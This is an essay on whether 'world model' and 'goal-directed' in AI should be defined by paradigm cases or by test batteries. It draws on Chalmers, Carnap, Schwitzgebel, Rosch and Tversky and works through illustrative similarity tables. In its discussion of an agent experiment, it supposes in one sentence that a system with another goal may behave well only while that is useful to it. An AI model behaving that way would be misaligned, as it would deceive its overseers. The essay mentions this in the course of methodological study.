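# Defining "world model" and "goal-directed" in AI by paradigm cases or by tests

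## Why do people disagree about what a world model or a goal-directed system is?

A world model is, roughly, something inside an artificial intelligence (AI) system that represents the state or workings of its environment. Goal-directedness is, roughly, the degree to which a system's behaviour serves some outcome. Neither term has an agreed exact meaning, and researchers who study the same system often disagree about whether either term applies. One common way to define such a term is to point to paradigm cases, examples that nearly everyone who uses the term accepts, and ask how closely a new system resembles them. Another is to use a test battery, a fixed set of tests whose combined result decides whether the term applies, or at least counts as evidence.

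People can agree on how a program works and what it outputs, yet disagree about whether it has a world model. Suppose a tic-tac-toe program consists of one long table that lists every possible sequence of moves and the board that results from each. The program looks up the moves and always returns the right board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, consider this program and think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, puts lookup tables at the weakest end of a scale of things that might count as world models, below a map, an orrery (a mechanical solar system with moving planets) and a full simulator. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this scale in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, but doubts that a lookup table should be called a world model at all.

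### Four uses of "world model"

In reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, the term "world model" has a fairly definite meaning. To act, the agent needs a policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as a mapping from the history of what the agent has observed and done, together with its task, to a probability for each possible next action. A world model predicts the results of actions. Given the present state *s* and an action *a*, it gives a probability for each possible next state, written *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), and usually a predicted reward as well. An agent can use these predictions to test a plan before carrying it out.

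David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised this usage in 2018. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* describes their world model as an encoder that compressed each observation and a dynamics model that predicted the next compressed state from the last. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) add in *World Models* that agents could learn entirely inside the simulations this network generated. Engineers build this kind of world model as a separate module, so nobody has to search for it.

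The idea is much older in cognitive science. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives. Neuroscientists later found cells in rats' brains that fire according to the rat's location. Li and colleagues count these cells as a world model in this sense.

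In research on language models, a world model is a representation of the state of the world that researchers can decode from inside the network. These networks learn to predict the next word of a text, and engineers don't build a simulator into them, so researchers have to look for a world model. As a network processes its input, each of its artificial neurons takes on a numerical value, called its activation. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from the activations, such as which squares of a game board are occupied. If a simple probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. Researchers may then intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

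Li and colleagues turn this usage into a formal definition. Their definition does not require a world model to predict the effects of actions, which is its purpose in reinforcement learning. They note in passing that the network Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model does not necessarily contain one under this definition.

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which predict frames, are also called world models, on the reasoning that a system must have modelled the world in some way to produce convincing footage of it. Often these systems don't take actions into account at all. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) separates a narrow reading, a predictor that takes actions into account and supports reasoning about interventions, from a broad one, any model that predicts or generates future states. It treats both as legitimate and attributes the shift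 from narrow to broad partly to overlapping uses. A model that predicts what a camera would see after an action can also serve as a simulator or a source of training data, and once people used the same model for all of these, they began to mix the two vocabularies.

Because the meaning of "world model" has drifted, a vision researcher may judge one by how good its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves an agent's performance. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that two papers can therefore both report strong progress on "world models" and have no result in common.

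New definitions have not made usage consistent. Zhu defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu also allows that a policy can contain a world model implicitly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to a compressed model of how the physical world changes, and requires it to handle data from all the senses. By this definition, a network that tracks the pieces in a board game has no world model, no matter how accurately a probe can recover the board from its activations. The paper acknowledges that others use the term differently.

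The people who made the term popular do not seem to have a settled meaning for it either. On 28 April 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) held a workshop in Singapore. Its description, ICLR's *World Models* (2025), notes that the concept had expanded to include systems like Sora. ICLR's *Current Development and Future Challenge of World Models* (2025) lists Ha and Schmidhuber for the discussion panel, along with Jeff Clune, Stefano Ermon and others. The panel was asked what they meant by a world model, and *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, written by someone in the audience, reports that the answers "differed substantially". This is one person's account, it does not record who answered what, and it proposes its own definition (a representation that recovers the hidden variables behind the observations). Still, the disagreement it reports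 fits the published definitions, and in February 2026 a *Panel Discussion* (2026) with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal again took up what the term should mean.

### Two readings of "goal-directed"

The stock example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese, where the question is whether the mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese. On the behavioural reading, the answer depends on what the mouse does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) quotes a definition of this kind from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. A mouse that takes the best turning at every junction scores highest, and one that wanders at random scores lowest.

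On the mechanistic reading, a goal is a state inside the system, and predicting the system's behavior well from outside is at most a sign of that state. Researchers who take this view train probes on activations to try to distinguish networks that have goals from those that don't. Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with both readings and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

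The readings give different answers about an experiment that Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a small grid to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in every run. They then removed the door but left the key, now useless, on the grid. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

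Someone who holds the behavioural reading can say that the model was to some degree directed at the key, and can measure that degree by how much the hypothesis of key-seeking improves predictions of its moves. Someone who holds the mechanistic reading will say that the counts don't settle this, since a goal and a mere bias towards conspicuous objects could produce the same steps. Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural and mechanistic evidence for two reasons. A system that fails at a task because it lacks the ability can look, from its behaviour alone, as if it lacks the goal. And a system with some other goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour is useful to it.

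### Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Some of this disagreement is surely about words. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to find out how much. It defines a verbal dispute as one that arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. In William James's classic example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it requires getting behind the squirrel. Once the parties separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

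People cannot always define their words precisely, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would help resolve the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly factual. Otherwise it was verbal, except in rare cases where the word is so basic that the language has no other way to state the issue. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, they stop using that word too and repeat the process.

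The dispute over whether the tic-tac-toe table "has a model" is verbal, because no disagreement remains once the term is banned. Both sides agree that the program stores every case, never errs, and could not handle a game outside the table.

The argument over language models comes out differently. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed and usable representation of the world that the text describes. LeCun and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati have put such networks' success down largely to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. Neither position needs the phrase "world model", and they support different predictions about what happens when a network meets something unlike its training data. Quanta Magazine describes one such check: a network gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan until researchers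 blocked 1% of the streets, at which point its performance collapsed. Anyone who had credited that network with a coherent street map was wrong about a fact. (The result concerns that network. It does not settle what other networks learn.)

For questions of the form "what is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered terms, one for each side's definition. A system is goal-directed₁ if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has a goal, and goal-directed₂ if an internal state that represents the outcome produces the behaviour. The two sides then don't need to argue over which of these is *real* goal-directedness, but they can still investigate whether systems that are goal-directed₁ are usually goal-directed₂ as well, and which property better predicts what a system will do in untested conditions. The fact that such questions remain does not show that most of the dispute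 is factual. On Chalmers's account, such sweeping verdicts are unwise anyway, because the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another.

Verbal disputes can still have practical consequences. Chalmers points to law and contracts, where a lot can depend on what a word covers. If a company promised extra safeguards for any goal-directed system, which systems got them would depend on which of the numbered terms the company meant.

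### Are these essentially contested concepts?

A more pessimistic possibility is that no amount of clarification will end the argument. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, held that this is true of arguments about art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. He explained it with an imaginary championship, in a game like skittles, that has no points or judges. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" because they think it plays the game best.

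Gallie's first five conditions describe such a concept. People use it to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. What counts can change unpredictably with circumstances, and each party knows that others contest its use of the concept. Gallie conceded that these conditions could also hold when people are simply confusing two concepts that share one word, so he added two more. All the rival users must derive the concept from an original exemplar whose authority they acknowledge, as every team in the game might look back to one great side of the past. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or improves on what the exemplar achieved. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, regards the exemplar as the key to the theory, though other interpreters play it down. *The Dual Character of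 Essentially Contested Concepts* describes Gallie's original thesis as highly controversial.

Craik's small-scale model is the best candidate for an exemplar of "world model". Ha and Schmidhuber drew on the psychology of mental models, and the search for hidden states in language models follows a similar idea. But this shared ancestry doesn't make Craik's model an acknowledged authority. Li and colleagues list Craik among several precedents and then base their definition on probing, while the case for calling video generators world models relies on an analogy with reinforcement learning in which frames replace states. "Goal-directed" has a better candidate, a hungry animal heading for food, which people can accept as an example on either reading of the term. But the animal is only a clear case, and hardly an achievement that later users try to live up to.

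Gallie's other conditions fit these terms less well. "World model" carries some prestige, but neither term exists mainly to praise. Competition between the uses has so far produced results that nobody can compare. Gallie contrasted contested concepts with rival scientific hypotheses, which scientists can decide between by agreed methods, and most people in these disputes do expect experiments to count as evidence. So neither concept seems to be essentially contested in his sense, and the disagreement may be fixable.

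### Carnap's four demands

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of repair "explication", which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. His example was the everyday concept "fish", which once included whales. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate".

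The example also shows the difference between necessary and sufficient criteria. A necessary criterion is one that everything under the concept meets, so anything that fails it falls outside the concept. A sufficient criterion is one that only things under the concept meet, so anything that meets it falls under the concept. Living in water is necessary for being a fish in the biologists' sense but not sufficient, because whales live in water too. The three parts of the simplified definition are sufficient only together.

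Carnap made four demands on a replacement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on his work stresses that each is a matter of degree:

- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, though some cases may change sides.
- *Exactness*: the rules for using the new concept are clearer than before.
- *Fruitfulness*: the new concept supports general laws and connects with established theory.
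- *Simplicity*: of the candidates that do well on the other three, the simplest wins.

A concept has no single correct replacement, but some replacements serve a given purpose better than others. Carnap's four demands are therefore a fair way to judge both paradigm cases and test batteries. Paradigm cases keep a concept close to its existing use but may leave its boundaries vague, while a battery can be as exact as its designers like and still drift away from what people meant. Carnap's procedure has a place for both approaches. As Brun describes it, one first clarifies the old concept informally, for instance with cases where it clearly does or does not apply, and only then lays down explicit rules for the new one.

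Peter Strawson objected that replacing one concept with another changes the subject. Carnap replied that nothing is lost by replacing the original wording if its looseness caused the problem. Both points apply to the network that Ha and Schmidhuber built, the best-known "world model" in machine learning. If a definition implies that this network may not contain a world model, the definition could have changed the subject. Or it may be worth excluding the network for the sake of a concept that explains more, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish.

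## How can a concept be defined by paradigm cases?

A concept can be defined entirely by examples, whereas in Carnap's procedure examples only prepare the way for explicit rules. Someone names a few things that fall under the concept and a few that don't, and the audience works out what else it covers. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel illustrates this with furniture. He lists tables, chairs, desks, lamps and ottomans as examples, and pictures, doors, sinks, toys and vacuum cleaners as non-examples. Most people who hear this will count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen, although he lists neither.

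He wants to define phenomenal consciousness, which philosophers describe by saying there is "something it's like" to taste coffee or feel a pain. He uses examples because he thinks the usual kinds of definition fail here. We can define a rectangle by its components, as a right-angled plane quadrilateral, but consciousness doesn't seem to have components, and anyone who proposed some now would beg the question against researchers who reject that analysis. We can define a heart by its function, pumping blood, but people disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" don't help either, since a person who doubts that phenomenal consciousness exists will also doubt that qualia do. "World model" is hard to define for a similar reason, since researchers who disagree about whether a world model must predict the effects of actions can't begin from a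 definition that requires it.

### Choosing the examples

The positive examples should be varied and uncontroversial. Schwitzgebel lists sights, sounds and pains, the mental image of the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear on the road, a craving for dessert, and dreams. If he had listed only sights, a reader might have thought he meant vision. These examples only help the reader find the concept and, unlike Gallie's exemplar, have no authority over later use.

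The negative examples should include some that closely resemble the positive ones. His list includes mental states that people don't experience, such as knowing that six times four is twenty-four while thinking about something else, or a standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45. These are more useful than fingernail growth, which people also don't experience but which is too unlike the positive examples to teach much. Without unexperienced mental states among the negative examples, a reader could take "phenomenally conscious" to mean "mental". He criticises earlier definitions by John Searle, Ned Block and David Chalmers partly because they offer too few negative examples.

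Disputed cases go on neither list. Researchers disagree about whether people feel their feet in their shoes constantly or only when they pay attention. Nobody knows whether a snail feels anything when a finger touches its eyestalk. If "conscious" meant "sensitive to touch", the snail would be conscious by definition, and if it meant "able to report on itself by introspection", the snail would not be. Schwitzgebel wants a concept that leaves the question about the snail open until people have evidence.

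Finally, the reader needs to know how to generalize from the lists. He says to pick the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack, without trying to be clever. Being conscious *and within 30 miles of the Earth's surface* also fits every example, but it isn't the first feature anyone would think of.

### How definition by example fails

Defining a concept by examples works only if exactly one obvious category fits them. Schwitzgebel imagines teaching his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, all in blue. She could conclude that the word means "rectangular thing on the left", or wonder whether red figures can be rectangles, but eight-year-olds don't think that way. So whether a definition by example works depends on its audience as well as its examples.

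The category can also turn out to be empty, broken or a hodgepodge. It is empty if nothing has the supposed feature. For example, if a witch must have magical powers, there are no witches. The category is a hodgepodge if the positive examples have nothing important in common. Schwitzgebel doesn't say exactly what "broken" covers, but it would presumably include a category whose requirements contradict each other.

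A definition by paradigm cases can survive a few wrong examples. In the comments on an earlier blog version, *Phenomenal Consciousness, Conceptualized as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Schwitzgebel pointed out that ancient people may have counted some planets among the "stars" and still had a usable concept of a star. The philosopher François Kammerer raised a harder problem in the same comments. He argued that people either pick out their own experiences under some description, which may already contain a dubious theory, or merely recognise them without grasping what they have in common. Schwitzgebel replied that people implicitly know what the examples share and can know this without a theory of its nature. This seems right for furniture, but it is less convincing where people learned to see the "obvious" feature by learning a theory.

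### Frankish's reply

Schwitzgebel was answering Keith Frankish, who holds that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion. Frankish had challenged his opponents to describe it in a way that avoids dubious assumptions but still gives the two sides something to disagree about. Frankish accepts Schwitzgebel's definition in his reply, *Not Disillusioned* (2016). He agrees that people have the states on the positive list and that these states may well share a feature, but he thinks the feature is whatever disposes people to *judge* that the states have special phenomenal properties. Since both sides can accept the definition, it doesn't settle their dispute. Frankish still values it as a "neutral explanandum", an agreed description of what a theory should explain.

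Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, finds it unclear why a definition by paradigm cases isn't substantive. In his view, people who deny that consciousness exists usually first build a dubious property into the concept and then show that nothing has it. He compares them to an imaginary 16th-century astronomer who argues that Copernicus has proved the Earth doesn't exist, because the Earth is by definition the motionless centre of the universe.

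I don't see a real conflict here.

Defining a concept by examples keeps a bad theory about it from changing what the concept means, but for the same reason the definition can't be used to refute the theory. Sutskever and LeCun could both accept a list of example world models that leaves out language models. They would still disagree about whether language models are world models, but they would be disagreeing about the same concept.

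### Going on by overlapping similarities

Schwitzgebel assumes that the positive examples share a feature. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a word can work well even if the things it applies to have no feature in common. His example is "game". Chess has winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win or lose, and patience has no competing players. Tennis and chess both take skill, but of different kinds. Wittgenstein found no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities. He called these "family resemblances" because build, eye colour and gait overlap among relatives in the same way. He compared extending a concept to spinning a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because any one fibre runs its whole length.

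On this view, a concept can be sound even if its cases share no common feature. The learner is meant to use the examples in a certain way, much as someone told "Stand roughly there" knows what to do without a chalk line. The examples are not a poor substitute for a definition that the teacher can't quite put into words. Nobody has drawn a boundary around "game", though anyone can draw one for a special purpose.

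A chain of overlapping resemblances can extend a concept far beyond its paradigm cases. In *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm*, Amanpour and Ghojogh (2026) turned family resemblance into a program that sorts data into groups. It links neighbouring data points whose resemblance exceeds a threshold, then puts all the points connected by a chain of links into one family. On points that form two spirals, a threshold of 0.90 produced many families, 0.70 produced six, and 0.60 produced the two spirals. The program can also set the threshold automatically, but only by maximising a score that its designers chose. Similarly, a chain of resemblances can easily connect Craik's small-scale model to Ha and Schmidhuber's network and then to Sora, but the resemblances alone don't determine where the chain should stop.

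### Going on by closeness to a typical member

We can also classify a new case by comparing it with a prototype, a summary of the features typical of the category's members. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes some members more typical than others. They took 20 items from each of six everyday categories and asked 400 students to list the attributes of some of them, with 20 students for each item. Each attribute is weighted by the number of items in the category that have it, and an item's family-resemblance score is the sum of its attributes' weights. An item therefore scores high if it has many attributes that many other members share.

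They then compared these scores with other students' ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Category | Correlation between score and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
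| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Yet the people Rosch and Mervis told about this generally insisted that the members must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and the best examples do have a lot in common. The paradigm cases used to define a concept may therefore seem to share an obvious feature even if the category as a whole has none.

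Rosch and Mervis couldn't establish cause and effect with everyday categories, so they also made up their own. One consisted of the strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter occurs in all six, and the first and last have no letter in common. The middle two score highest, at 21, and the outer two lowest, at 15. Students learned to tell sets like this from a contrasting set with none of the same letters. They made an average of 2.8 errors while learning the middle strings and 5.5 while learning the outer ones. After practice, they recognised the middle strings faster (560 against 692 milliseconds) and ranked them as more typical. These differences did not appear in control sets, where every string had the same score.

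Typicality also depends on what lies outside the category. When the researchers gave the control sets a contrasting set that shared some of their letters, students made 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped with it least and 12.6 on those that overlapped most. Similarly, the more typical a car looked in photographs, the fewer attributes it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles. These findings support Schwitzgebel's insistence on negative examples, since people seem to learn what a category is partly from neighbouring categories.

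But typicality differs from membership. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* notes that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, although people know that both are birds. Deciding membership by typicality requires a cut-off, and people don't have a stable one. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged 540 pairs of items and categories in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions.

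### Going on by underlying kind

A different approach is to use typical features to describe a concept's normal members, but not to settle what counts as a member. For example, relatives often look alike because they are related, but a child who looks like neither parent still belongs to the family. Hilary Putnam (1970) similarly argued in *Is semantics possible* that a green lemon is still a lemon, even if it never turns yellow, and that a three-legged tiger is still a tiger.

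In a later essay, *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam explained how pointing to an example can give a word its meaning. Suppose someone points to a glass and says "This liquid is called water." The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, as long as that stuff is also the same liquid as most of what people call water. If the glass contains gin, this condition isn't met, and the speaker falls back on another. Scientists have to discover what makes two samples the same liquid, which may take a long time.

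Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, a visitor from Earth would have called it water, and no chemist could have corrected the mistake. On Putnam's account it was a mistake all the same, because XYZ is not the same liquid as the water on Earth. (Someone could reply that the visitor had found a second kind of water. Putnam's argument depends on rejecting that reply.)

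Many kinds can't be defined by a formula, as water can by H₂O. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that some of them are "homeostatic property clusters", groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Interbreeding and common descent keep the features of a species together, although individual animals may lack some of them. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, credits this theory with solving a problem for accounts based on resemblance, which is that things can resemble one another in pairs without anything uniting them all. A red wooden block, a red metal ball and a wooden ball painted blue resemble one another in this way, by colour, material or shape. Boyd's theory adds a mechanism that unites the members of a kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, describe the theory as close to the standard view among philosophers of science,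 but object that it neglects many of the kinds scientists use.

A discovery can show that something resembling the paradigm cases was never an instance of the concept only if the concept is defined by their underlying kind. Whales resemble cod in many of the ways people notice first, since they have fins and streamlined bodies and live in the sea. Anatomists found that whales also have lungs and warm blood and suckle their young. If "fish" is defined by overlapping similarities or typical members, these are further attributes to count. They may make the whale less typical, but someone who still calls it a very untypical fish has made no error. If "fish" instead means whatever is of the same underlying kind as cod and trout, and whales are not of that kind, that person is wrong, and so was everyone who called whales fish before the anatomists' discovery.

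A definition by paradigm cases still leaves open what "the same kind" means. Lungfish are more closely related to whales than to trout, so no complete branch of the evolutionary tree includes all fish but excludes whales. "Fish" can therefore be a kind if kinds are defined by anatomy, but not if they are defined by descent.

### An illustrative list for "world model"

The following list is only an illustration of how the method might apply to "world model". It does not record an agreement among researchers.

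Positive examples:

- a driver's knowledge of her home town, which she uses to work out a detour
- the board and the rules of chess inside a chess program, which it uses to calculate positions several moves ahead
- the equations that a spacecraft's computer uses to predict its path after an engine burn
- the dynamics model in Ha and Schmidhuber's system

Negative examples:

- a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 °C
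- a robot vacuum cleaner that turns in a random direction whenever it hits something
- a video recording of a street
- a program that writes text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous word in a particular book

The tic-tac-toe table, Sora and today's language models go on neither list, because people disagree about them. Listing Ha and Schmidhuber's network is slightly risky, since Li and colleagues' definition may exclude it. But most people who use the term would apply it to this network, and a list with one mistake can still be useful.

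The list fails Schwitzgebel's condition because two obvious categories fit it. One is a part of a system that predicts the results of different actions. The other is a part that represents how things in the environment are arranged. A reinforcement-learning researcher will probably think of prediction first, and someone who probes language models will think of representation. Schwitzgebel could appeal to experiences that all his readers have, but "world model" has no everyday use, so what seems obvious depends on a person's training.

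He faced a similar problem, since "conscious and attended to" fits his examples as well as "conscious" does, and he solved it by choosing the concept with fewer commitments. That solution doesn't work here, because neither category is just the other with some commitments removed. A program can predict the result of any chess move without keeping track of a game in progress, and a railway control system can show where every train is without predicting anything.

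One remedy is to add the railway system to the list. People who use the term to mean prediction will count it as a negative example, and people who use it to mean representation will count it as a positive one. Each group's list then fits its own concept, and the two concepts can have numbered names, as Chalmers recommends.

Each group must still decide how to extend its list to new cases, such as adding Sora to the list for prediction. If membership depends on overlapping similarities, Sora easily qualifies, because predicting frames is rather like predicting states. If it depends on closeness to a typical member, Sora is at best an outlying case, since it often ignores actions. If it depends on sharing an underlying kind, researchers can't tell from Sora's videos and would have to find out whether it works the same way as the positive examples. But two of those examples, a driver's brain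 and a chess program's hand-written rules, may have no mechanism in common, in which case there is no underlying kind for Sora to belong to.

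## When is a new system similar enough to the paradigm cases?

Extending a concept by overlapping similarities, or by closeness to a typical member, requires a way to judge how similar two things are. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that similarity can't in general be distance between points in a space, as psychologists had long treated it, because people's judgements break the rules that distances obey. Distance is the same in both directions, but people say that an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse. And if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C. Yet Jamaica resembled Cuba because they are neighbours, Cuba resembled Russia because of their politics, and Jamaica didn't resemble Russia at all.

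### Tversky's contrast model

Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead. Suppose *a* is a new system with the set of features A, and *b* is a paradigm case with the set of features B. Some features belong to both (A ∩ B), some only to the new system (A − B), and some only to the paradigm case (B − A). The similarity of *a* to *b* is then

*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θ*·*f*(A ∩ B) − *α*·*f*(A − B) − *β*·*f*(B − A)

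The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is. In the simplest case, it adds up a weight for each feature. The nonnegative numbers *θ*, *α* and *β* determine how much each of the three sets counts. Only shared features matter if *α* and *β* are both zero, and only differences matter if *θ* is zero. Tversky derived this "contrast model" from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. One assumption, monotonicity, is that similarity rises whenever two things gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one.

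When someone asks how similar *a* is to *b*, the question is about *a*, and *b* is the standard of comparison. Tversky supposed that people therefore pay more attention to *a*, so that its distinctive features count for more (*α* > *β*). If we swap the two things and subtract one score from the other, the shared features cancel out:

*S*(*a*, *b*) − *S*(*b*, *a*) = (*α* − *β*)·(*f*(B) − *f*(A))

A less salient thing seems more similar to a more salient one than the reverse. A paradigm case is usually more salient than the things people compare with it, so a new system will tend to seem more like the paradigm than the paradigm seems like the new system.

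Tversky tested this on Israeli students. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the sentence "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea". Two other groups of 77 students each rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one.

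The model can also predict similarity ratings from features. In another study, 40 students listed the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others rated how similar each pair was. Counting shared and distinctive features gave a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting the features, partly by how many students had mentioned them, raised it to 0.87.

### A worked example: which machine is most like a hunting falcon?

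Tugby notes that a heat-seeking missile relentlessly pursuing its target behaves rather like a falcon after prey (*The property of goal-directedness*, 2024). The table below compares the falcon with a missile, a thermostat and a language-model agent. The first two features in the table, plasticity and persistence, come from a theory of goal-directedness that Tugby discusses. The other features, all the entries and the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

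| Feature | Falcon | Thermostat | Missile | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity: reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Persistence: compensates for disturbances on the way | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pursuit: chases a moving target | yes | no | yes | no |
| Detours: first takes steps that bring it no closer to the target | yes | no | no | yes |
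| Need: acts to satisfy a need of its own body | yes | no | no | no |
| Instruction: takes on whatever goal someone describes to it | no | no | no | yes |

Both a falcon and the agent that Arghal and colleagues tested take detours. The falcon may climb before it dives, and the agent fetched a key before it went through the door.

The agent shares three features with the falcon, has one that the falcon lacks, and lacks two that the falcon has. With *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and an initial weight of 1 for every feature, its similarity to the falcon is 3 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 2. The next table gives this score and the others, and shows the effect of giving one feature a larger weight.

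| Similarity to the falcon | Every feature weighs 1 | Detours weigh 3 | Instruction weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Missile | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Language-model agent | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The agent ranks second, first or last, depending on the weights. The middle column of scores suits someone who thinks pursuing a goal is mostly planning, and the last column suits someone who thinks a system that will pursue anything has no goals of its own. Both people can accept the falcon as a paradigm case and agree on every entry in the first table.

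But the missile scores higher than the thermostat in every column, and would with any positive weights. It shares with the falcon every feature that the thermostat does, plus pursuit, and neither machine has a feature that the falcon lacks. In cases like this, monotonicity determines the ranking, so people don't need to agree on the weights.

Similarity is also asymmetric in this example. If each feature counts equally, the agent's similarity to the falcon is 2, but the falcon's similarity to the agent is 3 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.75.

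We can't tell from these numbers whether the agent is similar *enough* to count as goal-directed. Tversky's scale, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero, so a positive score doesn't mean that something belongs to the category. Tversky also describes a ratio model, which divides the weight of the shared features by that same weight plus *α* times the weight of one item's distinctive features and *β* times the weight of the other's, so every score falls between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the thermostat scores 0.73, the agent 0.75 and the missile 0.86. A cut-off of 0.7 would admit all three, and a cut-off of 0.8 only the missile. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and the only good basis for that choice is what the concept is for.

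Comparison has one advantage over a strict definition, because it can treat a system as a worse example without automatically excluding it. Tugby discusses machines that consistently overshoot their target and never recover. If a system must reach its outcome to be plastic, and must be plastic to be goal-directed, then a missile that always overshoots isn't goal-directed, which seems wrong. In the comparison, a missile that lacks only plasticity has its score reduced from 2.5 to 1.25, level with a working thermostat.

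### Goodman's objection: similar in what respect?

The change in ranking fits an argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) argued that a claim of similarity has almost no content until someone specifies the respects that matter. At an airport, for example, which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A spectator may notice their shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about where they are going and who owns them.

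Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if any set of things counts as a property, any two things share equally many. In a world of *n* things, that number is 2ⁿ⁻², since a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 things. In a world that contained only the falcon and the three machines, any two of them would share four properties, so the falcon would have exactly as much in common with the thermostat as with the missile.

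David Lewis answered that most of these properties don't count toward similarity. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* quotes his distinction between "abundant" properties, which can be as arbitrary as we like, and "sparse" ones, which make things similar when they share them. For example, a raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but that doesn't make them alike. This distinction answers the counting argument, but it is less useful for choosing the rows of the table, since "takes detours" probably isn't a sparse property.

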